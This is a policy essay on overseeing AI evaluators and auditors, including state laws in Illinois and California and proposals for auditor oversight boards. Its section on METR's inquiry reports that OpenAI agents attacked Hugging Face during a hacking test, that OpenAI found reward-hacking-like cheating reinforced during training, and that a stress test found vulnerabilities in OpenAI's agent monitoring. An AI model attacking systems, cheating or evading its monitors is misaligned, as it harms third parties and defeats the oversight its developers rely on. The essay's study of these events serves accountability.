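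In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum added the conditions that embedded evaluators should keep full editorial control and have no other significant commercial business with the developer. The second condition could exclude a consultancy that also helps sell the developer's products. The Forum wants each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say publicly where they disagree. This is a sensible substitute for inspection, since a careless evaluator would have to explain why others reached a different result. However, it works only if the evaluators examine the same question, and the developer would still choose all of them.

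In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, also issued best-practice guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance may carry more authority in evaluators' negotiations than their own letter, but developers are not legally required to follow it.

### The developers' practices

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for companies that build frontier models. Its report series *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes how members use outside assessors. They may ask an assessor to confirm the company's evaluation, test the model by different methods, or supply expertise the company lacks.

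Confirmation is the closest to an audit. An assessor might rerun the company's tests, especially when a model scores just below a danger threshold. The assessor might also check whether a test measures what the company thinks it does. For example, a model may answer microbiology questions well without being much help to someone making a biological weapon. The assessor can also examine whether the company's evidence supports its conclusion that a model is safe to release.

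The Frontier Model Forum's practices describe competent work well, but they give an assessor no rights. The Forum presents them as current practices rather than prescribed standards, and companies use them "where appropriate". It even allows a company's own staff to run some tests that use different methods, if those staff are sufficiently independent of the team that did the original work.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, while AEF-1 favours deeper access. Developers legitimately worry that assessors can lose secrets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its publicly accessible systems. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. However, the developer decides what information is necessary, and an evaluator may not know what to ask for until it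 has seen more.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund for assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum could start. Brundage has suggested a similar arrangement, in which "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research. Pooling the money would stop a developer from rewarding a lenient evaluator directly. But if contributions were voluntary, developers could cut off funding for an inquiry they disliked, as American accountants did to the Public Oversight Board in 2000.

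### The case for building a profession first

An overseer can't judge evaluators until someone has worked out what good evaluation is and who is competent to do it. The British government's 2025 roadmap starts with these questions, through its voluntary code and skills framework.

Two findings support this order. Bogen, writing for the Center for Democracy & Technology, found that terminology was loose, and the Ada Lovelace Institute's study with Data & Society described disagreement among New York's bias auditors over advising clients. A regulator that registered "AI auditors" at that point would have had to take sides with little experience to guide it. It might also have written immature methods into law or required qualifications that nobody could yet teach.

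A profession can develop methods faster than a legislature can, and practitioners may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. The Frontier Model Forum wants common methods because, without technical standards, assessors structure their work differently and the results are hard to compare.

Voluntary bodies can take a very long time to start disciplining their members, as Britain's actuaries did. American accountants twice tightened their rules under threat of government oversight. The British roadmap would be more likely to produce real discipline if it set a date for deciding whether the voluntary code had worked.

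A code of ethics also binds only the assessor, so it would not have helped New York's auditors to get data from software vendors.

ISO/IEC 42006 has more force but a narrower scope. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies' AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard used in Britain's accreditation scheme. An accreditor such as UKAS can refuse to recognise a certification body that does not meet them. But the requirements apply only to certifying management systems, so METR can test a frontier model without meeting them.

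### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills. OpenAI let three outsiders examine what had happened: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that on July 29 the investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These covered which models were involved, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and whether they had collaborated or concealed anything. OpenAI requested a question on whether the design of its hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

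The agreement did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, June 26 to July 13. Those dates excluded incidents during training that had begun in May and a breach of OpenAI's own systems that continued after July 13.

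The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two, because OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could request records but not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they could not question the main model involved, an internal one that OpenAI had shut down and restricted.

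At first the evaluators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They noted in a draft that the evidence was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader set of 1,196, some of which they already had. To test whether important transcripts were still missing, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each came from. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check, similar to one a financial auditor might use, although OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

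The investigators could not read all of this in six days because most transcripts were extremely long. They delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and used an estimated $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR took no payment. OpenAI also raised their usage limit for the model from 40 million to 400 million tokens (small pieces of text) a minute and turned off filters that had interfered with the analysis.

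GPT-5.6 Sol was a poor choice of independent reader because about 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running the same model. It also made mistakes. One analysis agent left a lot of data out of an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The model tended to take the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so the investigators worried that its summaries were too charitable. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

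These were serious weaknesses, but the alternatives also had drawbacks. OpenAI would probably have been reluctant to send confidential transcripts to a rival's model, and human readers would have needed far more time. The investigators checked some of the work by hand but had to accept much of it on trust. A later inspector could test the work by having people or a different model reread a random sample, if somebody had kept the records.

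OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the inquiry. The private version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. The investigators also made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments.

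METR acknowledges in a footnote that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents. It says that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive conclusions. Bak-Coleman thinks no conflict-of-interest rule can remove this fear of losing access. METR deserves credit for disclosing it, but readers still cannot tell which sentences would have been harsher without it.

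The inquiry meets some of the evaluators' own standards better than others. METR received no fee that could depend on the result, explained its methods and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. But under AEF-1, evaluators should control scope and presentation, and METR had to share that control with the company it was investigating. The standard is for evaluations rather than incident inquiries, so the comparison is imperfect.

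METR called the inquiry an "excellent precedent". A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* criticized OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, by law if necessary. Both views are reasonable. Outsiders learned far more than they would have without the inquiry, but OpenAI decided which questions they could answer.

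On the day METR published, OpenAI released its own account, which covered training. According to MINT Research, OpenAI found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that later training had reinforced the behaviour. METR had not seen this account before publication, and checking it was outside the agreed scope. Michael Chen, an AI adviser to California's emergency services office, called for outsiders to examine the training findings in depth.

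METR kept its access to OpenAI. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI may be willing to accept criticism, or METR's restraint in August may have helped preserve the relationship.

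## How California and Illinois regulate AI auditors

METR investigated OpenAI at the company's invitation and largely on its terms. Laws that Illinois and California passed in 2026 give some AI auditors a firmer position. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year, but it has nobody to check the auditors' work. California will register auditors and can remove bad ones, but neither of its two new laws requires developers to hire an auditor.

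### The annual audit in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on July 6, 2026. The House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Mary Edly-Allen, its chief sponsor in the Senate, said in a statement published by the Illinois Senate Democrats that she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill.

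Most of the Act follows California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. An early draft of the California law also required yearly audits, but legislators removed the requirement, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Illinois became the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), written for clients of the law firm Skadden.

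The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies its audit duty to a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. A dangerous model trained with less computing would fall outside the Act.

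From January 1, 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack unsupervised, or escaping control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, how the company protects unreleased models from theft, and risks from the company's own use of its models.

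The duty to hire an auditor starts on the same day, or 90 days after a company first meets the two tests, whichever is later. The Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so the first report could appear well after January 2028.

The auditor has to decide whether the company has "substantially complied" with this part of the Act. Companies write their own frameworks, so a company that promises little will find it easier to comply, though the list of ten subjects limits this problem somewhat. The same part of the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a conscientious auditor would have to check whether the company's evidence supports its claims, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Some auditors might check only that the right documents exist.

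### Who may audit, and what they can see

Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. No state official has to approve the choice of auditor. Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Frontier AI has no such standards yet, so auditors and their clients will have to work out what the phrase requires.

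The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so a conflict of interest remains. The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares in the developer would surely count, but it is less clear whether the ban covers a consultancy that helps sell the developer's products or a nonprofit that accepts free use of the developer's models.

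Auditors have much stronger rights to access. The developer must let them see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the documents it publishes under the Act. METR had to negotiate for this kind of material. However, the list of penalized violations does not include refusing access, so the state's Attorney General would probably have to argue that an audit without proper access was not the audit the Act requires.

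To protect its secrets, the developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and bar them from copying or removing anything or taking notes. Auditors do not have to keep working papers. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but that report might be the only record available to anyone who later wants to check how the auditor reached its conclusions.

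The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The report must describe the auditor's methods, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, any serious departures from the Act and any conflicts of interest among the people who did the work. Many voluntary evaluations give readers less information than this.

The developer decides what to redact, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety. It must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It sends the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version. The officials who enforce the Act may therefore see no more of the report than the public does. They could perhaps obtain the full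 version through a lawsuit, but they would first need a reason to sue.

Anthropic's proposal for regulation, published in June 2026, was stronger on this point. Under it, the outside evaluator would publish a review of the developer's risk report and comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Confidentiality would be almost the only limit on what the evaluator could publish.

The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just meets the Act's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The Act penalises only developers, so an auditor who signs a worthless report faces no penalty under it. Developers also pay compulsory fees to cover the state's costs. These fees are a small version of the levy that funds the PCAOB, but Illinois has no inspectors.

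### How California's SB 813 shrank

SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a proposal to hand much of AI regulation to private bodies. Under that proposal, as described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), California's Attorney General would have designated "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. Each would have written a plan for judging whether AI developers took enough care, which the Attorney General could not modify. The organisations would then have certified AI models and applications.

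Certification was voluntary, but if a certified system injured someone or damaged property, the defendant could avoid liability unless the misconduct was intentional. The committee gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars but keeps them on the road. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold the company or the developer liable, because the AI was certified.

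The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. Certifiers would audit their own independence from the industry, and the Attorney General would have few ways to monitor them. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and thought that only a handful of organisations would qualify.

Supporters, including a group of academics, argued that AI was changing too fast for ordinary government agencies and that independent experts could update standards more quickly. Consumer Attorneys of California replied that courts could already take good standards into account, and that people harmed should not lose their right to sue if the certifier's standards were poor.

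McNerney compromised in April 2025. Under the amended bill, a court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care, but a victim could rebut that presumption with evidence. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill had dropped both the private regulators and the presumption by June 2026.

In their place, McNerney proposed a seven-member public commission. Two members would come from AI businesses, and the others would include an academic expert on AI safety, representatives of workers and civil society, and the Attorney General or a deputy. The commission would write minimum standards for complying with state law and "advanced" standards for systems that went well beyond it. Independent verification organisations (IVOs) would be auditors with the expertise to apply the advanced standards.

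The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and all the other industries that use AI. It preferred established standards bodies, which bring together thousands of specialists. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the standards would go through the state's usual rulemaking process, with public comment and court review.

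Legislators removed the commission before the final vote on August 30 and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on September 9, together with AB 1405.

Dropping the liability shield was sensible, since it would have left victims to bear the harm from certifiers' mistakes. But the shield was also developers' main reason to seek certification, and legislators did not replace it with a duty or another strong incentive. Losing the commission did more damage to oversight, because the commission would have written standards for assessing AI systems, while the agency has to write criteria for choosing the assessors.

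### What remains in SB 813

The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the agency has designated for demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must publish the criteria and application requirements by January 1, 2028, but it has no deadline for designating the first IVO.

Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider at least each applicant's technical staff, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. The agency must also hold working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology, but their employers will be the IVOs' clients and may prefer lenient criteria.

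An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a favourable report, but an IVO could still be lenient in the hope of repeat business. The market-rate requirement does not help much while the market has so few buyers.

The agency also has to write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. They must take account of:

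- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in an application, audit report or required disclosure
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- lapses in cybersecurity
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence

These grounds are broad enough to allow early action. BF Borgers, the Denver audit firm, had poor documentation and doubtful competence years before the SEC closed it, and a regulator with these grounds would not have needed to prove fraud. But someone has to notice the problem first. An IVO must report every year on its methods and on changes to its governance and funding, but it can redact parts of the report and does not have to hand over any of its audits.

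Suspension would also be a mild punishment. SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. An auditor that lost its designation might attract fewer clients, but it could keep auditing as long as it obeyed AB 1405.

The new law keeps a small part of the original liability benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Consumer Attorneys of California had argued that courts could already treat audits in much the same way.

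### The registry in AB 1405

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, has more force. From January 1, 2029, only those on a state registry may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version would have started two years sooner.

A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires would probably count. A voluntary test of how well a model can hack computers probably would not count, so much of the work that METR and other AI evaluators do could continue without registration. An audit done only for Illinois also seems to fall outside the law, since auditors register by listing the California laws they work under.

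Registration is easy. An auditor supplies contact details, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses. It doesn't have to pass an exam or show the agency an earlier audit. The agency must publish a warning that registration is not an endorsement, but some clients will probably treat it as one.

The law's rules on independence are more demanding than New York City's:

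- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though ordinary payment for the audit is allowed.
- It may not audit a system or control that it materially designed, built or ran for the client.
- Its staff may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.
- It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

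The ban on negotiating for a job closes a gap that Bak-Coleman found in the AI Evaluator Forum's rules. But, like New York's ban on working for the client, it ends when the audit ends. Earlier versions of the bill would have made auditors wait 12 months, but legislators dropped that rule. A long wait would shrink an already small field, though it might still have been worth requiring of the people who lead audits.

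Auditors must give the client a signed report that explains what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access, but nobody has to publish it. Auditors must also keep the report and the evidence behind it for at least ten years, which allows later checks that the Illinois Act does not make possible.

The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of a violation, and may obtain the information it reasonably needs. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so with good reason. If the agency finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The law does not provide for fines.

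### The exemption for accountants

Licensed accountants and their firms must register, but they can follow their profession's rules instead of the law's requirements on independence and most of its requirements on reports. The profession's rules include the ethics code and attestation standards of the AICPA, the accountants' national association. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

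There is a reasonable case for exempting accountants. They already answer to a licensing board that can revoke their licences, and two sets of independence rules could conflict. The board is also a state body, so exempt accountants are not purely self-regulated. But AICPA members will be bound by rules their own profession writes, while the auditors they compete with must follow the state's. The Board of Accountancy will also need people who understand AI well enough to recognise a bad AI audit.

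### Whether a registry came too early

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature". Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that AI auditing had no objective standards and no professional framework for judging auditors. A registry without them would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and "breed distrust", according to the website Citizen Portal. In a joint letter, the Chamber and three technology associations called the AI audit industry "virtually non-existent".

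This objection is partly right. A register that accepts every applicant gives clients almost no information about quality, and could make a careless auditor look official. New York's experience also shows that auditors who follow vague rules can produce results that nobody can compare. Under AB 1405, auditors must use widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", which gives them little guidance when none exist.

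Registration does more than advertise auditors, which weakens the objection. A state that knows who is auditing and can demand records going back ten years is better placed to learn what good work looks like. Rules against auditing one's own work or negotiating for a job with the client also do not depend on technical standards. The delay until 2029 gives the agency time to write criteria under SB 813 first.

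The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, answered the complaint about standards by supporting the two bills as a pair. It said there were no reliable standards for who was qualified to test advanced AI, and that technical rules written into law could become obsolete before they took effect, while a standing commission could keep them up to date. The Omidyar Network (2026), which funds technology policy work, also backed the bills as complementary. But both groups were supporting the June version, and legislators then removed the commission that was supposed to supply the standards.

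Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigned for AB 1405, compared AI audits to the audited accounts that businesses depend on, and called the registry "a good first step". McNerney argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026). CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Newsom's office described the laws as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. That description is generous, since neither law explains how to test a model or how much evidence an auditor needs.

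Registration fees could also be a problem for small auditors. The agency estimated that the 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Fees may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and their fees had to raise $5 million, each would pay $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but a small nonprofit might not be able to. The state could charge less and pay the difference.

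### Five powers, and the two that are missing

The PCAOB can register auditors, set standards, inspect audits routinely, discipline firms and publish what it finds. The table compares the three new laws with that list.

| Power over auditors | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | No | Voluntary designation as an IVO | Compulsory for covered audits from 2029 |
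| Set standards | No, the Act refers to "generally accepted" ones | Criteria for becoming an IVO | Independence rules, which the agency can add to |
| Inspect routinely | No | No | No, but the agency may investigate reported violations |
| Discipline | No, penalties apply only to developers | Suspension or loss of designation | Removal from the registry and referral to the Attorney General |
| Publish findings about auditors | No | Not required | Not required |

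Illinois has none of the five powers over auditors. It relies on the developer to choose a good auditor and on readers of the redacted report to notice if the auditor is bad. California can register and discipline auditors. It also has some power over standards, because the agency can adopt further professional rules on matters such as competence and objectivity.

Neither state provides for routine inspection, which is the most serious gap. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies at BF Borgers without waiting for a complaint. New York's consumer department mostly waited for complaints and missed most of the possible violations that the state Comptroller's staff later found.

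Complaints may work even less well under AB 1405. Job applicants in New York could look for a published audit, but in California only the client is certain to see the report, and a client whose auditor was too lenient has no reason to complain. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own employees, so the protection against retaliation may be one of the law's most important provisions.

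California's agency might be able to fill part of the gap. SB 813 lists the minimum that the agency must consider when it designates an IVO, so the agency could also require IVOs to open a sample of their audits to inspection. It would need specialist staff to read those audits, but the enacted bill neither appropriates money nor includes the fees that an earlier version would have charged IVOs. Under AB 1405, the agency can adopt regulations "reasonably necessary" to carry out the law, but an auditor could argue in court that legislators chose only investigations after complaints.

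The other missing power is publishing findings about auditors. California will publish what auditors tell it about themselves. It must store reports of misconduct and share them with other state agencies where enforcement requires it, but it doesn't have to tell the public what it concluded. A developer choosing an auditor, or an insurer reading an audit, may therefore never learn that the agency investigated the auditor and found poor work. The public would see an auditor's removal from the registry, but only after the harm was serious enough to justify removal.

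The two states' laws could support each other. A developer that needs an audit in Illinois could choose a California IVO, and Illinois could later require developers to do so. This would be difficult at first because the Illinois duty begins on California's deadline for publishing its criteria, a year before California's registry has to open.

### Proposals in other states and Congress

A Virginia law enacted in 2026, SB 384, directs officials to evaluate the feasibility and likely effects of an IVO framework, according to DLA Piper. TechNet, a technology trade association, cited a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut when it opposed SB 813. It feared that developers would face conflicting definitions of best practice in different states. Illinois can partly address this by letting developers comply through a federal law with equivalent or stricter audit requirements.

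Congress has not passed such a law, but the Great American AI Act, a draft released in June 2026, would create oversight closer to the PCAOB's than either state has. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed it. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the IVOs, set their standards of practice, review their audit results and discipline those that broke the rules. It would also publish summaries of the findings, but only in aggregate. Reviewing results is a weaker check than inspecting the work behind them, but someone other than the client would at least see the results of every audit.

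California lawmakers have introduced the Assure Act, which would place outside auditors inside AI companies and let state officials stop the training of a model in an emergency, according to a December 7, 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report described in AIAIAI.FYI's *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms* (2026). Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would also extend the state's AI rules to more companies and more of the model development process.

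If the bill passes in this form, it will guarantee work for California's auditors, which SB 813 and AB 1405 do not. The case for checking those auditors will also be stronger, because a state official deciding whether to halt a training run may have to rely on the judgement of an auditor who has spent months inside the company. Such an auditor sees far more than a visitor but also gets to know the people whose work is under review. The bill is still at an early stage and could be cut back heavily, as SB 813 was.

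## Which oversight structure fits AI evaluators and auditors

Illinois will require AI audits and California will register AI auditors, but neither state's laws provide for routine inspection of the auditors' work. The history of financial auditing suggests that inspection would help, though how far that history applies depends on how similar AI auditing is to financial auditing. The table compares the two, along with New York's bias audits.

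| Feature | Audits of American listed companies | New York bias audits | Assessments of frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled standards | Detailed rules for accounts and audits | A formula, with loose rules on data | None that are both detailed and widely accepted |
| Assessors and clients | About 1,500 audit firms and thousands of companies | 11 known auditors and 116 known audits in 16 months | A few developers and a small group of evaluators |
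| Who pays | The audited company | Usually the employer | Donors or the developer, and only the developer under Illinois law |
| Secrecy | The accounts are public but the working papers are not | The results are public but the data are not | Developers often withhold the most informative evidence |
| Speed of change | Last year's accounts stay the same | Employers need a new audit each year | A developer can change a model within days |
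| Outsiders at risk | Investors | Job applicants | Potentially anyone |

Some of these differences strengthen the case for an outside overseer. An investor who distrusts an auditor can sell the shares, but someone an AI model might harm has no contract with the assessor, cannot see the evidence and may never hear of the assessment. Other differences make an overseer's job harder, because rigid rules would work badly for models that change within days and methods that experts still dispute.

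The payment problem exists in many other trades. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared 13 kinds of audit, from organic farms to nursing homes, and reviewed research on what makes audits work. In the two-year Indian experiment, pollution auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firm they audited. Car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one.

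Familiarity is also a problem, since inspectors in a study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits were more lenient at places they had inspected before. AI developers choose their evaluators and often invite the same ones back, so both problems probably apply. Rotating evaluators would reduce familiarity, but a new evaluator would need time to learn the developer's systems, and there are few qualified replacements.

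### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose an audit oversight board, either inside a public agency or as a separate public-interest institution. It would set the scope and standards of audits. It could make auditors rotate between clients, stop them from selling other services to those clients and discipline those who broke the rules. It might also vet auditors before they received access to AI systems. Raji and colleagues consider auditors' lack of access the greatest weakness of current AI auditing.

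They would also prefer a regulator or accreditor to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay the auditor. This goes further than American financial regulation, which lets companies choose and pay their own auditors. A public register would hold at least a summary of every audit, and a national incident-reporting system would help auditors find AI systems that were causing problems.

The main weakness of the proposal is that its evidence comes from trades with clearer standards, such as organic farm inspection, which has a federal rulebook. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is selective and that one reform may depend on another, since access may do little good if the auditor is not independent. They also decline to say whether legislation or self-regulation should bring about the reforms, although a board without legal powers might have no more influence than the FRC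 has over actuaries. A board could still start with rules on who pays auditors and what else they may sell, because these rules do not depend on settled technical standards.

Brundage and colleagues have a more specific institution in mind. They want policymakers to create a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would have the final say on its standards, which would give them legitimacy. The body would accredit auditors, examine their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. It could also fine auditors or refer serious cases for enforcement. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than the government does, helping it compete with AI companies for staff.

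Such a body could do harm by writing immature methods into its standards, because auditors would then concentrate on meeting the standards even after the methods were obsolete. Brundage and colleagues would avoid this by keeping the goals of an audit fixed and letting the methods change. That would help, but standards can also be too general to catch weak firms, as they were in American peer review. The AI body would therefore need to state at least some duties precisely, such as which records an auditor must keep.

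The auditors could also capture the board, because its inspectors would come from the same few hundred specialists as the auditors themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose giving people from outside both AI and auditing significant representation on the board. They also suggest letting several governments appoint and remove board members, so that no single government controls it. This might guard against what happened at the PCAOB, where the SEC was able to replace nearly all of the members at once. But governments that disagree about AI might also fail to agree on a board, and it would be hard to set up quickly.

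In the meantime, Brundage and colleagues want companies, donors and insurers to pay for independent studies of audit quality. Such studies could test whether different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Disagreement would not always mean bad work. In one study that Raji and colleagues cite, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. Training and peer review made such inspectors more accurate and consistent, which supports using peer review to teach assessors even where it is too weak to police them.

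### Private regulators that compete for clients

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, would give private organisations a much larger role. The government would set the results it wanted and license several private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company covered by the law would have to hire a licensed regulator, but could choose which one and switch later. The regulators could impose requirements and fines. They would compete on cost and efficiency, but not by offering less safety, because a regulator that missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

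Hadfield and Clark think governments are bad at inventing the technology needed to regulate AI. AI companies are better at it, but they answer to their managers, not the public. A market for regulation would give investors and engineers a reason to develop better tests outside those companies, while elected governments would still decide what the tests had to achieve.

In the main example, which concerns biological weapons, the government would announce a date by which developers of frontier models had to hire a licensed "red-teaming" company, which attacks a model to find its flaws. A group of experts would decide which companies deserved a licence. At first they would apply the general principle that a company's work must justify high confidence that attackers cannot use the model to make certain toxins. They would add specific requirements as they learned more.

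*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws heavily on this idea, in the hope that competing private bodies will discover new ways to govern with the help of AI. California's SB 813 also began as a plan for private regulators, although developers could have ignored them.

Hadfield and Clark name several dangers themselves. If only two or three companies develop a kind of AI, there may be too little business to support competing regulators. Regulators may also help their clients cheat. Hadfield and Clark cite the credit rating agencies, which had no formal government oversight before 2008, and Boeing's 737 MAX, which crashed after repeated official warnings that oversight was inadequate.

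They answer that the government must check the regulators' results and be willing to revoke licences. Rival regulators might expose cheating, and the government would have only five or ten regulators to watch instead of, say, 1,000 companies. Having fewer organisations to watch could be a real advantage for hiring software or medical AI, but the advantage disappears for frontier models because there might be more regulators than developers.

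Judging regulators by results is also difficult when the worst results are rare. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars, but a year without a biological attack is weak evidence that a regulator tested models well. The experts would have to judge its methods instead, and the standards for those are unsettled. Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments could stress-test some regulators' procedures. For frontier AI, officials could secretly plant a flaw in a test model and see whether the regulator found it. This would measure the regulator's skill directly, but only at finding the kinds of flaw officials had thought of.

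How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two methods. A "bounty" pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe behaviour. A "vigilant" incentive pays the regulator unless the government discovers that it missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught.

The bounty can fail to keep regulators thorough. Suppose thorough testing costs a regulator $1 million more than superficial testing, and the bounty for catching an unsafe company is $3 million. In the model, companies see how thorough their regulator is before they decide how to behave. If it is thorough, they behave safely. The regulator then catches nobody and loses $1 million, so it has no reason to stay thorough.

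Now suppose the government offers $2 million under the vigilant method. A thorough regulator keeps $1 million after its costs. A superficial regulator keeps the full $2 million if nobody discovers its failure and gets nothing otherwise. Thorough testing is therefore more profitable on average if the government discovers more than half of such failures.

These figures are invented, and real companies may not know how thorough their regulator is. But the result shows a problem with relying on the market. Bova and colleagues conclude that the government must keep a strong capacity to monitor AI, because someone has to find what private regulators miss. Competing regulators would therefore also need oversight.

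### Accreditation and the PIP breast implants

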